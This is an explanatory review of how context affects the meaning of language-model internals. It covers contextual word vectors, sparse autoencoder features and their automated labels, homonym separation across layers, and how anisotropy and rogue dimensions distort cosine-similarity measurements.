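# How Far the Meaning of a Language Model's Internal Units Depends on Context, and What That Does to Explanations

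## What units, contexts and descriptions are

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text will continue. Training determines what each part of the model does, and researchers have to work it out afterwards. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that attempts this. Its researchers often split a model into small components and give each a short description, such as "color words" or "the Golden Gate Bridge". These descriptions usually leave out the surrounding text, but the network takes that text into account at nearly every step, so a component's behavior can change when the text does. Whether its description remains accurate depends on what the component is, what counts as context, and what the description claims.

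### Why a word has no single vector

A model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers) for each one. At this stage "bank" has the same vector wherever it appears, apart from information about its position. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, call this vector a context-free definition. With only these definitions, a model could do little more than guess that "pie" might follow "apple".

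The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update for token $i$ at layer $l$ as

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

where $h$ is the token's vector, $a$ is the contribution of the attention step and $f$ is the contribution of the feed-forward step, also called the MLP. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, it is simply the sum of the starting vector and the output of every earlier layer.

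Context enters through $a$, because attention copies information from the residual streams of other tokens into the current one, while the feed-forward step works on one token at a time. If "water", "mud" and "fish" came earlier, some of their information is added to the total for "bank", which moves toward the riverside sense, whereas an earlier "loan" would move it in a different direction. The next layer starts from the altered total, so differences can build up. By contrast, the model with no layers that Elhage and colleagues consider can learn only which token tends to follow which, as "Obama" follows "Barack".

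In GPT-family models, a token can't attend to later text, so the only context that can affect its vector is the text before it. In some older models, such as BERT, the text on both sides can affect the vector.

### Neurons, directions and features

A layer's activations are the numbers it produces for one token, and a unit is any component of them that gets its own description. The simplest unit is a neuron, which is a single coordinate of the activations. Researchers mostly study neurons inside the feed-forward step, where each coordinate goes through a nonlinear function that acts roughly as a threshold. The residual stream has no such natural coordinates. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights to match would not change the model's behavior.

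A direction is therefore a better unit in the residual stream. It is a line in activation space along which a concept is thought to vary, and we read it by projecting the activation onto the line. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models store concepts this way. Beckmann and Queloz give the example of a "furriness" direction, with descriptions of cats landing far along it. They caution that a reading does not always measure how much of a property something has. Being the Golden Gate Bridge is not a matter of degree, so a high reading along a Golden Gate direction means only that the text gives strong evidence of the bridge or makes it prominent.

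Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, a property called polysemanticity. This is easy to confuse with polysemy, which is when a word has several related senses. "Paper", for example, can mean a material, a newspaper or a scholarly article. A unit that responded only to the concept of scholarly articles could be active on "paper" in "she submitted the paper" and silent on it in "a sheet of paper". It would not be polysemantic, even though the word is polysemous. A neuron that responded to scholarly articles, cake recipes and Korean text would be polysemantic, whichever words those texts contained.

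The usual explanation of polysemanticity is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than a layer has coordinates. If every concept needed a direction at right angles to all the others, a layer with 1,000 coordinates could hold only 1,000 concepts. Allowing angles slightly off 90 degrees makes room for many more, and for a fixed tolerance the number grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. But directions that aren't at right angles interfere with each other. Two directions 80 degrees apart have a cosine of about 0.17, so an activation of 10 along one produces a reading of 1.7 along the other. A model can tolerate this interference because only a few concepts matter in any one text (a passage on the Eiffel Tower rarely involves quantum physics) and because its nonlinear steps filter out weak readings. Single neurons still end up helping to represent many concepts.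 Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, call superposition the likely cause of polysemanticity, and Beckmann and Queloz treat it as a working hypothesis that may prove false.

A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to undo the packing. It is a separate network that researchers train on activations from one place in a model, and it rewrites each activation $h$ as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

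$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder, on the left, turns $h$ into a much longer list $z$ in which nearly every entry is zero; $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function that sets low values to zero. The decoder, on the right, multiplies each nonzero entry by its own column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ and adds the results to approximate the original activation. Training penalizes errors in the approximation and, in the basic design, also penalizes large or numerous entries in $z$. Without some such constraint on $z$, the network could copy $h$ into it without separating anything.

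Each dictionary entry is a feature. Its value in $z$ measures how active it is on the current token, and its decoder column is its direction. A feature's encoder weights determine when it is active, and its decoder weights determine what it adds.

The word "feature" has other uses. Rai and colleagues use it for any human-interpretable property of the input that activations encode. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) calls a dictionary entry a latent. Researchers still dispute how well these entries match the concepts a model uses.

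### How a unit gets its label

A dictionary for one layer often holds tens of thousands of features, too many to label by hand. The automatic method now in general use goes back to Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They had one model, GPT-4, write labels for another, GPT-2, and OpenAI, where they worked, released the results for all 307,200 of its neurons. The standard version, which Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) describe in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, has three steps:

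1. Run the model over a large collection of text and record how active the unit is on each token.
2. Select the passages with the highest activations, sometimes with a few from lower in the range.
3. Show these passages to a second language model, the explainer, and ask it to describe what they have in common.

Many pipelines then score the label by how well it predicts activations on further passages. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, estimated that labeling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $1,300 with an open model or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with roughly $200,000 with earlier methods.

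The labels end up in public directories. The main one, Neuronpedia, lets people search some 50 million units by label text or by running a passage through a model. A unit's page shows the passages that activate it most, how often it is active, and its top logits (the tokens whose scores it raises most). In practice, people often see only the label. The LessWrong post *how a failed experiment broke and fixed my view on feature*, from May 2026, compares labels to variable names, which let a programmer follow code without reading every definition.

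The same post includes a label that doesn't fit even some of its feature's ten strongest passages. The feature is in layer 41 of Google's Gemma 3 27B, and its label, based on the five strongest passages, describes instructional text on the print-on-demand site Redbubble. The top three passages are about Redbubble, but the fourth resembles a honey shop's FAQ, the seventh is a note about a bug fix, and the eighth is an encyclopedia-style article about an Indian forest bandit.

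Other labeling methods use different evidence. Lin (2025), *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, by Neuronpedia's founder, describes one that also gives the explainer the unit's top logits and the tokens that come right after each peak of activation. For one unit in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, the older method had produced the label "citation numbers". The new method produced "say 8" because the next token was always 8. The unit's top logits had nothing to do with 8, so the new label is based on what came next in the sampled texts and not on any measured effect. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) use no sample texts. They feed the feature's vector, without any context, to a model that translates activations into English. They report passable labels for some features, do not know why the method works when it does, and warn that such translators can confabulate.

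### What "meaning" can refer to

A unit's "meaning" can refer to what activates it, what information can be read from it, or what it does to the output. Each needs its own kind of test. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, uses sentiment as an example. A feature may predict whether a text is positive, and amplifying it may make the model's writing more positive, but neither result shows that the model relies on the feature when it judges sentiment.

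Researchers learn what activates a unit by feeding the model chosen texts and recording the unit's value. They can also work in the other direction and infer something about the text from the unit's value alone, often by training a small classifier called a probe. Rai and colleagues stress that a successful probe establishes only a correlation, so the model may never use the information. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes information that is "encoded" from information that is "used". To find out how a unit affects the output, researchers intervene by changing its value and observing how the model's predictions change.

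Some units have a label that is fair however it is interpreted. Beckmann and Queloz recount the example of Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature was active on mentions of the bridge in many languages and on pictures of it, and it reached its highest values only when the bridge was present. When Anthropic's researchers fixed it at ten times its normal maximum, the model wrote that it was the bridge.

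What activates a unit often differs from what the unit does to the model's output. OpenAI acknowledged from the start that its labels described only what activates a neuron. A neuron active on periods might be used to predict a capital letter or to count sentences, and the label "periods" would fit both. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a feature that makes a model produce words related to reputation but is activated by inputs with no simple pattern. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found a feature that is active on competitive business and financial text and promotes the concept of war. Only the two facts together suggest its role, in phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

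They also compared input-based and output-based descriptions of 100 features in Gemma 2. The two descriptions were similar in 41% of cases. In 23% they described different aspects that made sense together, in another 23% the output-based description was a more general version of the input-based one, and in 13% they had no clear relation. The sample contained only descriptions that had passed both input-based and output-based tests, so bad labeling probably doesn't explain most of the mismatch.

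What activates a feature, what its value reveals about the text, and how it affects the output can differ, as an invented example shows. Suppose the passages that activate a feature most strongly are all railway notices, with peaks on "delayed", "late" and "held up", and the explainer labels it "train delays". For those passages, the label is right about what activates the feature. But if the feature is active only where an organization is addressing its customers, its value also reveals something about the kind of text, which the label omits. Suppose also that amplifying the feature raises the logits of "apologize" and "inconvenience". An engineer who amplified it to get text about trains would get apologies instead, so the label would be wrong about the output.

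### The question, stated precisely

Huang and colleagues show how much a label claims if one takes it literally. They treat a label $E$ as standing for a set of strings $[\![E]\!]$, all those that fit it. To say that $E$ explains a unit $u$ is then to say that, for every input $q$ in the test set,

$$u(q) > 0 \quad \text{if and only if} \quad q \in [\![E]\!]$$

Even this requires some decisions, such as whether "years between 2000 and 2003" includes 2003. But the formula leaves out the rest of the text. A context-free description implies that the rule holds wherever the unit is read. Likewise, a label about effects implies that raising the unit pushes the output toward $E$ whatever the input text.

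The label rests on much less evidence. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" but is labeled "year 2000 and 2001". Bills and colleagues scored labels on five top-activating passages and five random ones. If one text in 10,000 contains "2001", the random passages will include it about 0.05% of the time, so the scoring will almost never reveal that half of the label is false. It will also tend to miss errors that appear only in rare kinds of context.

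The question is whether a label with no conditions attached predicts a unit's behavior in contexts other than those it was written from. The relevant cases are those where the same label for the same unit works in some contexts and fails in others. The "train delays" feature would be such a case if it did not activate in a novel when the heroine misses her connection. A label that is equally wrong everywhere does not show that the unit's meaning depends on context. A unit can also be sensitive to context and still have an accurate label. For example, a feature that is active on "bank" only in financial text depends heavily on the surrounding words, but "bank, the financial institution" describes it completely.

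The network's design leaves open whether a feature's meaning depends on context. An active feature always adds a multiple of the same decoder column to the residual stream, which suggests a constant meaning. But later layers receive that addition mixed with everything else in the stream, and because these layers are nonlinear, the same addition can lead to different outputs.

Sun and colleagues describe a pair of features in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with nearly opposite directions. The pair seemed to track facts about a casino and the search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare and a press conference in another. Any label based on the first passage would be wrong for the second. The researchers suspect that the pair tracks whatever ideas are current in the text, but they could not rule out that each feature has a single fixed meaning too abstract for anyone to have named.

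## How much a word's vector changes from one sentence to another

A model computes a unit's value on a token from the token's vector at the unit's layer, so context can change that value only by changing the vector. If "bank" had the same vector in a fishing story and in a loan agreement, every unit computed from that vector would have the same value in both. Most measurements of how much a word's vector changes between contexts use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

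### Three measures and a baseline

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, compared ELMo, a two-layer recurrent network, with BERT and GPT-2, both twelve-layer transformers. The test sentences came from collections in which the same words recur. For example, "dog" appears in one sentence about a panda dog running on the road and in another about a dog trying to get bacon off his back. Ethayarajh kept only words that appeared in at least five different contexts and applied three measures to their vectors.

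Self-similarity is the average cosine similarity between a word's vectors in different sentences. If a word $w$ has vectors $h_1, \dots, h_n$ at layer $\ell$, one for each of its $n$ contexts, then

$$\text{SelfSim}_\ell(w) = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{j<k}\cos(h_j, h_k)$$

A value of 1 means that context makes no difference to the vector's direction. Lower values mean more contextual variation.

Intra-sentence similarity compares the words within one sentence. For a sentence of $m$ words with vectors $v_1, \dots, v_m$ and mean $\bar{v}$,

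$$\text{IntraSim}_\ell(s) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i}\cos(\bar{v}, v_i)$$

Intra-sentence similarity helps to explain a fall in self-similarity. It is high if the vectors of a sentence's words all move toward one point, so that "dog" and "bacon" both take on the sentence's topic, and low if each word's vector changes in its own way.

Maximum explainable variance is meant to show how well one fixed vector could replace all of a word's contextual ones. Ethayarajh stacks the word's vectors into a matrix with singular values $\sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots$ and takes the share that belongs to the single best direction:

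$$\text{MEV}_\ell(w) = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

All three measures need a correction, because a model's vectors tend to point in similar directions and unrelated words then look alike by cosine similarity. This tendency is called anisotropy. If directions were evenly spread, random pairs of words would have an average similarity of 0. Ethayarajh estimates the actual average in each layer from randomly sampled words in different contexts, and subtracts it:

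$$\text{SelfSim}^*_\ell(w) = \text{SelfSim}_\ell(w) - \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[\cos(x, y)\right]$$

The correction can reverse a conclusion. Suppose a word has a self-similarity of 0.95. If the average similarity between random words is 0, the word's vector hardly changes from one sentence to the next. But if that average is 0.99, the corrected value is −0.04. The word's vectors in different sentences are then less alike than the vectors of unrelated words, so the word varies a great deal by the standards of that layer. A similarity of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees between vectors, and 0.99 to about 8 degrees.

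Some recent models have baselines that high. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports that random vectors at mid-depth have an average similarity above 0.85 in every model from five families, and that the average is 0.99 or more in some layers of OPT and Qwen3. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) also found anisotropy in BERT and Llama.

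### What the 2019 measurements found

In GPT-2, the average similarity between random words' vectors was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose to almost 1 in the last layer. After the correction, self-similarity fell with depth in all three models. It was lowest in GPT-2, where a word's vectors from different occurrences were hardly more alike in the last layer than those of random words.

In ELMo, the vectors of words in the same sentence became more similar in higher layers. In BERT, they became less similar, but stayed more similar than the vectors of random words. In most layers of GPT-2, they were no more similar than the vectors of random words.

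After the correction, maximum explainable variance averaged below 5% in every layer of every model. Ethayarajh concludes that a single fixed vector would be a poor substitute for the word's contextual vectors.

The 5% figure may not measure how well a single vector could represent a word. If a word's vectors have about the same length, the formula can't give a value below their average cosine similarity. In GPT-2's layers 2 to 8, the average similarity was about 0.6 even between random words and higher between occurrences of the same word, so the share before correction should be at least 60%. Ethayarajh reports about 30%. One possible explanation is that the calculation measured variation around each word's average vector, as principal component analysis normally does. In that case, the figure describes only how the vectors scatter around their average, which could still represent the word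 well.

Ethayarajh's benchmark results suggest that a fixed vector keeps much of a word's meaning. Fixed vectors taken from the best direction in BERT's first layer scored 0.315 on SimLex-999, a test of word similarity, while GloVe, an older system that gives each word one vector, scored 0.194. They also scored higher than GloVe on most of the other benchmarks.

The finding about function words doesn't depend on this calculation. Words such as "the", "of" and "to" were among the words with the lowest self-similarity in every layer, even though they don't have several distinct meanings in the way that "paper" does. In ELMo, the five lowest were "and", "of", "'s", "the" and "to".

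### Senses as a list and senses as clusters

Ethayarajh found that some of the words whose vectors vary most between sentences have few senses. This is strong evidence against the idea that a model stores one vector for each sense of a word and uses context to choose among them. If it did, a word with one sense would have a self-similarity of 1, and only ambiguous words would vary. Ethayarajh attributes the variation to the number of different contexts a word appears in.

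A newer experiment supports the finding but suggests that explanation is incomplete. In *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) put 800 words into the same 128 sentence templates, so that every word had equally varied contexts, and ran the sentences through ten models with up to 32 billion parameters. They also estimated how much information each word carries on its own by inserting it into 150 questions and measuring how far it moved the model's answers from the average over all words. In most models and layers, the vectors of the words that carried the least information varied the most.

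Common words and words with unspecific meanings tended to carry little information, while famous names carried a lot. Many templates produce ungrammatical sentences with some words, but the pattern held when Cho and colleagues removed those sentences. They used uncorrected cosines, but this matters little here because all words in a layer share one baseline, so subtracting it would not change their order.

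The vector for a word with one sense, such as the pronoun "he", might vary so much because the word refers to a different person in each story, and the model needs information about which one. Cho and colleagues found that male names change the vector for "he" more than the one for "she", and that nouns for living things change the vector for "who" more than the one for "which". A good part of what varies in a function word's vector may therefore be information about other words.

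Other studies from around the time of Ethayarajh's found that a word's vectors do group by sense. In *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) collected up to 1,000 Wikipedia sentences containing a chosen word and plotted BERT's vectors for that word in two dimensions. The vectors for "die" formed three clear clusters, one for each of three meanings. Within one cluster, the sentences were arranged roughly by how many people had died, which is a finer distinction than a dictionary makes.

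The researchers then used the clusters to classify senses. They averaged BERT's vectors for each sense in a training set of labeled text and assigned each new occurrence to the sense with the nearest average. This simple method had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 71.1, slightly better than the best earlier system. Always guessing a word's most common sense, which ignores context, scored about six points lower, at 64.8. The classifier improved with vectors from each successive layer.

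Coenen and colleagues also suggest that word sense takes up only part of the space. A trained projection from 768 dimensions to 128 kept the accuracy at about 71%. But a random projection to 128 dimensions still gave 69.6%, so most of that result comes from how well any projection of this size preserves distances.

BERT doesn't always separate a word's senses. In the Galician examples in *Exploring the Representation of Word Meanings in Context* (2021), it separates "cálculos" meaning calculations from "cálculos" meaning gallstones from layer 3 onward, but it doesn't separate the senses of "queixo" in any layer. Words in similar sentences also tend to have similar vectors, whether or not they share a meaning. *Word meaning in minds and machines* (2020) found that context moves the vector for "bank" toward the right sense in both BERT and GPT-2, but cautions that this is an easy test, because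 a vector can move in the right direction without representing the meaning in detail. GPT-2's vector for "lead" was closer to the sense of an advantage in every context.

A word's vectors can cluster by sense even when they vary widely from sentence to sentence. Suppose each vector is the sum of a sense vector of length 1 and a scatter of length 1.5 that differs between sentences and spreads evenly over 768 dimensions. Two occurrences with the same sense would have a cosine of only about 0.31. If the word had two equally common senses at right angles, its self-similarity would be about 0.15, which looks like extreme contextual variation. But hardly any of the scatter would fall along the two sense directions, so a classifier that assigned each vector to the sense with the nearest average vector would almost never be wrong. The evidence does rule out a model whose vectors contain only the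 sense.

### Where senses separate in decoder-only models

Current chat models are decoder-only, so like GPT-2, they can't use later text when computing a word's vector. *Exploring Layer-wise Representations of English and Chinese Homonymy in Pre-trained Language Models* (Ma, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compared ten decoder-only models with ten BERT-style ones on 100 English homonyms (words with unrelated meanings, such as "bank"). Each homonym appeared in ten sentences per meaning.

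Their measure deals with a weakness in simpler comparisons. Two sentences that use "bank" in different senses also differ in their other words, so some distance between the two vectors would be there even if the sense were the same. Ma and colleagues therefore calculate the similarity between occurrences with the same sense and between occurrences with different senses, correct each for anisotropy, and subtract:

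$$\text{D-score} = \text{AngSim}^*_{\text{same}} - \text{AngSim}^*_{\text{cross}}$$

They use angles instead of cosines, so a D-score of 17 means that different senses are about 17 degrees farther apart than occurrences of one sense, after the correction. The best layer varied widely between families:

| Model | Best layer for English | Depth | D-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 9 of 12 | 75% | 9.6 |
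| GPT-2 XL | 48 of 48 | 100% | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 of 28 | 21% | 16.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6 of 32 | 19% | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8 of 28 | 29% | 14.0 |
| DeBERTa v3 large (BERT-style) | 12 of 24 | 50% | 25.3 |

In Llama and Qwen, the vectors for a word's different senses are farthest apart in the early layers and then move closer together. Liu, Kong and colleagues (2024) also found that Llama 2 encodes word meaning more strongly in its lower layers than in its higher ones. Ethayarajh found that a word's vectors vary more across contexts in deeper layers, but the separation between senses therefore doesn't follow that pattern in these models.

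The best result came from DeBERTa, which is far smaller than the Llama and Qwen models but can use text on both sides of the word. Part of the distance between senses may reflect a word's grammatical role, because homonyms whose senses belong to different parts of speech, such as "fly" the insect and "fly" the verb, separated more clearly than those whose senses are both nouns or both verbs.

In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) tracked word vectors and next-token predictions through the layers of GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 32B. For each ambiguous word, they wrote one sentence per meaning and measured the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between the word's two vectors. In Qwen, the median distance for homonyms rose from 0.38 in early layers to 0.63 in the middle,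 then fell to 0.42 in late layers. In Llama, it rose from 0.48 to 0.55, then fell back to 0.48. But the difference between the model's predictions for the two sentences kept growing from the early layers to the late ones.

When the researchers moved a late-layer vector from one sentence into the other, about 95% of the ten most likely next tokens matched those of the sentence it came from. The vectors clearly still differ in ways that affect the output, even though cosine similarity captures less of the difference. The high percentage is unsurprising, because few layers remain to change the result after such a late swap.

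It is less certain how much of the measured distance is due to word sense. Scott and colleagues checked whether position and grammatical role could explain it by comparing "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". In Llama's middle layers, the distance between the two was 0.22, well below the 0.55 for homonyms. But the two "cat" sentences contain the same words, while the homonym sentences differ in topic and wording as well as sense. The study doesn't compare uses of a word in the same sense in two unrelated sentences, as the D-score does.

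One of the published example pairs also gives the clue to the word's meaning too late. It compares "The bank of the river was muddy" with a sentence about going to the bank to deposit money. "River" and "deposit" both come after "bank", so neither can affect the vector for "bank" in a decoder-only model. Any distance between the two vectors comes from differences in the text before "bank".

### The same meaning in different words

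Contextual variation would be easier to interpret if researchers could hold meaning fixed and change only the wording. Two 2026 studies try to do this with vectors for whole sentences. They compute each sentence's vector by averaging the vectors of all its tokens or by taking the last token's vector.

*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) used sets of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase, and a distractor that shares most of the original's words but means something different. In an invented example, the original is "The dog chased the boy", the paraphrase is "The boy was pursued by the dog", and the distractor is "The boy chased the dog". A layer passes if the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor.

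Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 had failures at every depth, though fewer in later layers. Even in those layers, similar wording still makes the vectors of sentences more similar. Models trained specifically to compare meanings were almost perfect when the distractor changed a name or other entity, but performed poorly when it changed only an attribute, such as a color, or who did what to whom.

Rizwan and colleagues also trained probes to identify the input token from its vector. The probes did best in the earliest layers and worst around the middle, then partly recovered. Performance on many tests of sentence meaning also dipped in those middle layers, so meaning is not necessarily clearest where the token's identity is hardest to recover.

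Godoy Ortiz (2026), in *Meaning Contracts*, measured how far sentences spread out when they express the same property. The 1,200 sentences cover 40 properties, such as being hot, in five languages. For "The object is hot", there are three kinds of comparison across languages:

- an exact translation, "Das Objekt ist heiß";
- a different wording of the same aspect, the German for "It has a very high temperature";
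- a different aspect of the property, the German for "You would burn yourself on it".

The distances are in units of the layer's usual spread. If $u_i$ are the main directions in which the layer's sentence vectors vary, and $\lambda_i$ is the variance along each, then

$$d(x,y)^2 = \sum_i \frac{\left((x-y)\cdot u_i\right)^2}{\lambda_i}$$

The Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to a shift along a direction in which sentences vary little than to an equal shift along one in which they vary a lot.

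In Llama 3.2 3B, when each sentence was represented by the average of its token vectors, exact translations were 9.6 apart on average, different wordings of the same aspect were 13.1 apart, and different aspects were 17.4 apart. The order was the same in Pythia 2.8B, Qwen2.5 3B and Gemma 4 E4B. Across the models and both kinds of sentence vector, the distance between different wordings was 4% to 37% larger than the distance between exact translations, and the distance between different aspects was another 1% to 37% larger.

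With averaged vectors, sentences that express one property in different ways were usually farther apart than sentences about unrelated properties. Cosine similarity at first grouped sentences mainly by language. After Godoy Ortiz removed at least the four directions with the most variance, sentences about the same property became the most similar, followed by sentences about related properties and then unrelated ones. This order held in 19% to 76% of layers, depending on the model, at the settings used for the main results. The distance measure therefore determines whether rewording a sentence appears to be a larger change than changing the property it describes.

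Exact translations stayed close in all 92 checks in which Godoy Ortiz estimated the layer's usual spread in other ways, while the full ordering held in only 41. But the comparison doesn't completely isolate meaning. "Das Objekt ist heiß" matches "The object is hot" word for word, so the shared sentence pattern may help keep the two close. "You would burn yourself on it" describes a consequence of heat, so some of its distance may reflect a real difference in meaning.

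A second experiment in *Meaning Contracts* made phrases more specific. "Report" became "audit report" and then "environmental audit report", while a control series added unsurprising details, as in "written dated report". Each phrase appeared in 16 sentences. As phrases became more specific, the vectors for those sentences drew closer together, and this effect was stronger than in the control series at 97% to 100% of layers. Cho and colleagues likewise found that the vectors of single words varied least for words with the most specific meanings. The models in *Meaning Contracts* all have between 3 and 5 billion parameters, so its results may not hold for much larger ones.

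### What a moving vector implies about units

A word's vector can change a lot without any unit changing its meaning. Suppose that, in a sparse autoencoder, "bank" activates a "noun" feature and a "river" feature in a fishing story, but the "noun" feature and a "finance" feature in a loan agreement. If every active feature has a value of 1 and the features' directions are at right angles, the cosine similarity between the two vectors is 0.5. The word varies considerably by Ethayarajh's first measure, even though each feature is active exactly where its label applies.

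High cosine similarity doesn't guarantee stability either. If a vector has a length of 100 and a feature at right angles to it goes from 0 to 10, the old and new vectors still have a cosine similarity of about 0.995. The feature has gone from inactive to active, but the average similarity over whole vectors would barely show it. Cosine similarity is even less informative when a few coordinates with very large values dominate it, as they do in some models.

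The measurements matter more directly for labels that name a word. The label "the word 'bank'" implies that a feature responds the same way wherever "bank" appears, which is risky to assume when the vector it receives differs so much between sentences. The risk is greatest for function words. If a feature's strongest passages all peak on "the", an explainer may well label it "the word 'the'", although the feature may be responding to a topic that attention has copied there from earlier words. A label such as "financial institutions" implies a different pattern of responses, which measurements of whole vectors can't test. Testing it requires measuring the feature itself on sentences that use the same word in different senses and on sentences that express the same sense with different words.

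## Anisotropy and why similarity scores can mislead

The vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.99. Without the first coordinate, they become (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have a similarity of 0. The first coordinate is the same in both vectors, so it can't help tell them apart, but it is large enough to account for the whole score.

Anisotropy, the tendency of a model's vectors to point in similar directions, can arise in just this way. Ethayarajh corrected for it by subtracting the average similarity of random words, but in a layer where that baseline is 0.99, a word's corrected self-similarity can't exceed 0.01, however stable the word is. Suppose (10, 1, 0) and (10, 1, 0.2) are vectors for two occurrences of one word, and (10, 0, 1) belongs to an unrelated word. The two occurrences have a similarity of 0.9998. Subtracting the baseline leaves about 0.01, so the word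 seems hardly more like itself than like any other word. Without the first coordinate, the two occurrences still have a similarity of 0.98, while the similarity between (10, 1, 0) and the unrelated vector falls to 0.

### One coordinate out of 768

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, checked whether real models behave like this. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per coordinate, so they could calculate how much each coordinate $i$ adds:

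$$\cos(u,v)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

They averaged each coordinate's contribution to the similarity over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. The models were GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa (a retrained variant of BERT) and XLNet, each with 12 layers and 768 coordinates. If every coordinate contributed equally, each would supply about 0.13% of the average similarity. In XLNet, a single coordinate supplied 99.0% in layer 10 and 99.6% in layer 11. In the older systems GloVe and Word2Vec, no coordinate supplied more than about 11%.

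Timkey and van Schijndel call the dominant coordinates rogue dimensions. These coordinates have averages far from zero and vary a lot. In XLNet's last layer, the largest contributor averaged 180, while the other coordinates averaged −0.08.

A rogue dimension with the same value on every token would compress the similarity scores into a narrow range, but differences between scores would still come from the other dimensions. A rogue dimension that varies widely from token to token is worse, because it determines which pairs look alike. To find out which kind they had, the researchers removed the dimensions that contributed most, recalculated every similarity, and measured how much of the variation in the original scores the new ones explained ($r^2$).

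| Model and layer | Average similarity of random tokens | Share from the largest coordinate | $r^2$ after removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 0.819 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 0.046 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 0.566 |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.884 | 97% | 0.028 |

In BERT's layer 11, removing one of the 768 coordinates changes the similarity scores so much that the original scores barely predict the new ones. In GPT-2's last layer, three to five coordinates had to be removed to bring the $r^2$ between original and new scores down to 0.232. (The published figures for three and five are identical in every layer of every transformer, so one set is probably a copying error.) Euclidean distance has the same weakness. In GPT-2's layer 9, removing a few high-variance coordinates left an $r^2$ of 0.002.

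Similarity scores can misrepresent what a model uses, because the coordinates that dominate them, called rogue dimensions, may matter little to its predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel tested this by ablation in the last four layers, setting one coordinate at a time to zero and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. In GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the dominant coordinates made almost no difference. The mismatch was smaller in BERT. Removing a rogue dimension often had more effect than removing an ordinary one, but the size of the effect bore little relation to that dimension's share of the similarity.

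Rogue dimensions were especially sensitive to periods and to the first token of a text. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, pairs of first tokens had an average similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere. A researcher who compares a word at the start of one text with the same word in the middle of another may therefore mostly measure the difference in position.

The remedy they recommend is standardization. For each coordinate, they compute the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ over a large sample of text, and then replace each value $x_i$ with

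$$z_i=\frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Subtracting the mean removes any constant offset, and dividing by the standard deviation stops a coordinate from dominating just because it varies more. Subtraction alone helped in most models, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions varied most. After both steps, the similarities between words agreed better with human ratings in nearly every layer. The late layers did about as well as the middle ones, although earlier studies had concluded that late layers represent word meaning poorly.

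Standardization removes a known distortion, but it gives every coordinate equal weight, and the ablations show that some coordinates affect predictions more than others. A standardized cosine therefore still doesn't measure what the model uses.

### Which of the 2019 findings survive

Timkey and van Schijndel also repeated three of Ethayarajh's measurements, before and after removing the five coordinates that contributed most. They confirmed that the models are anisotropic and found the same in RoBERTa and XLNet. After the removal, the average similarity of random tokens was at most 0.25 in every layer. Removing the largest contributors is bound to lower the average, but removing only five of 768 was enough to lower it this far.

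Ethayarajh's most striking finding about context was that in GPT-2's last layer, a word's vectors in different contexts were hardly more alike than those of random words. Without the five coordinates, they were clearly more alike than random pairs in every layer of every model. Removing the coordinates also made the models more similar to each other. Words in the same sentence had followed different patterns in BERT and GPT-2, but now grew steadily more alike with depth in all four models.

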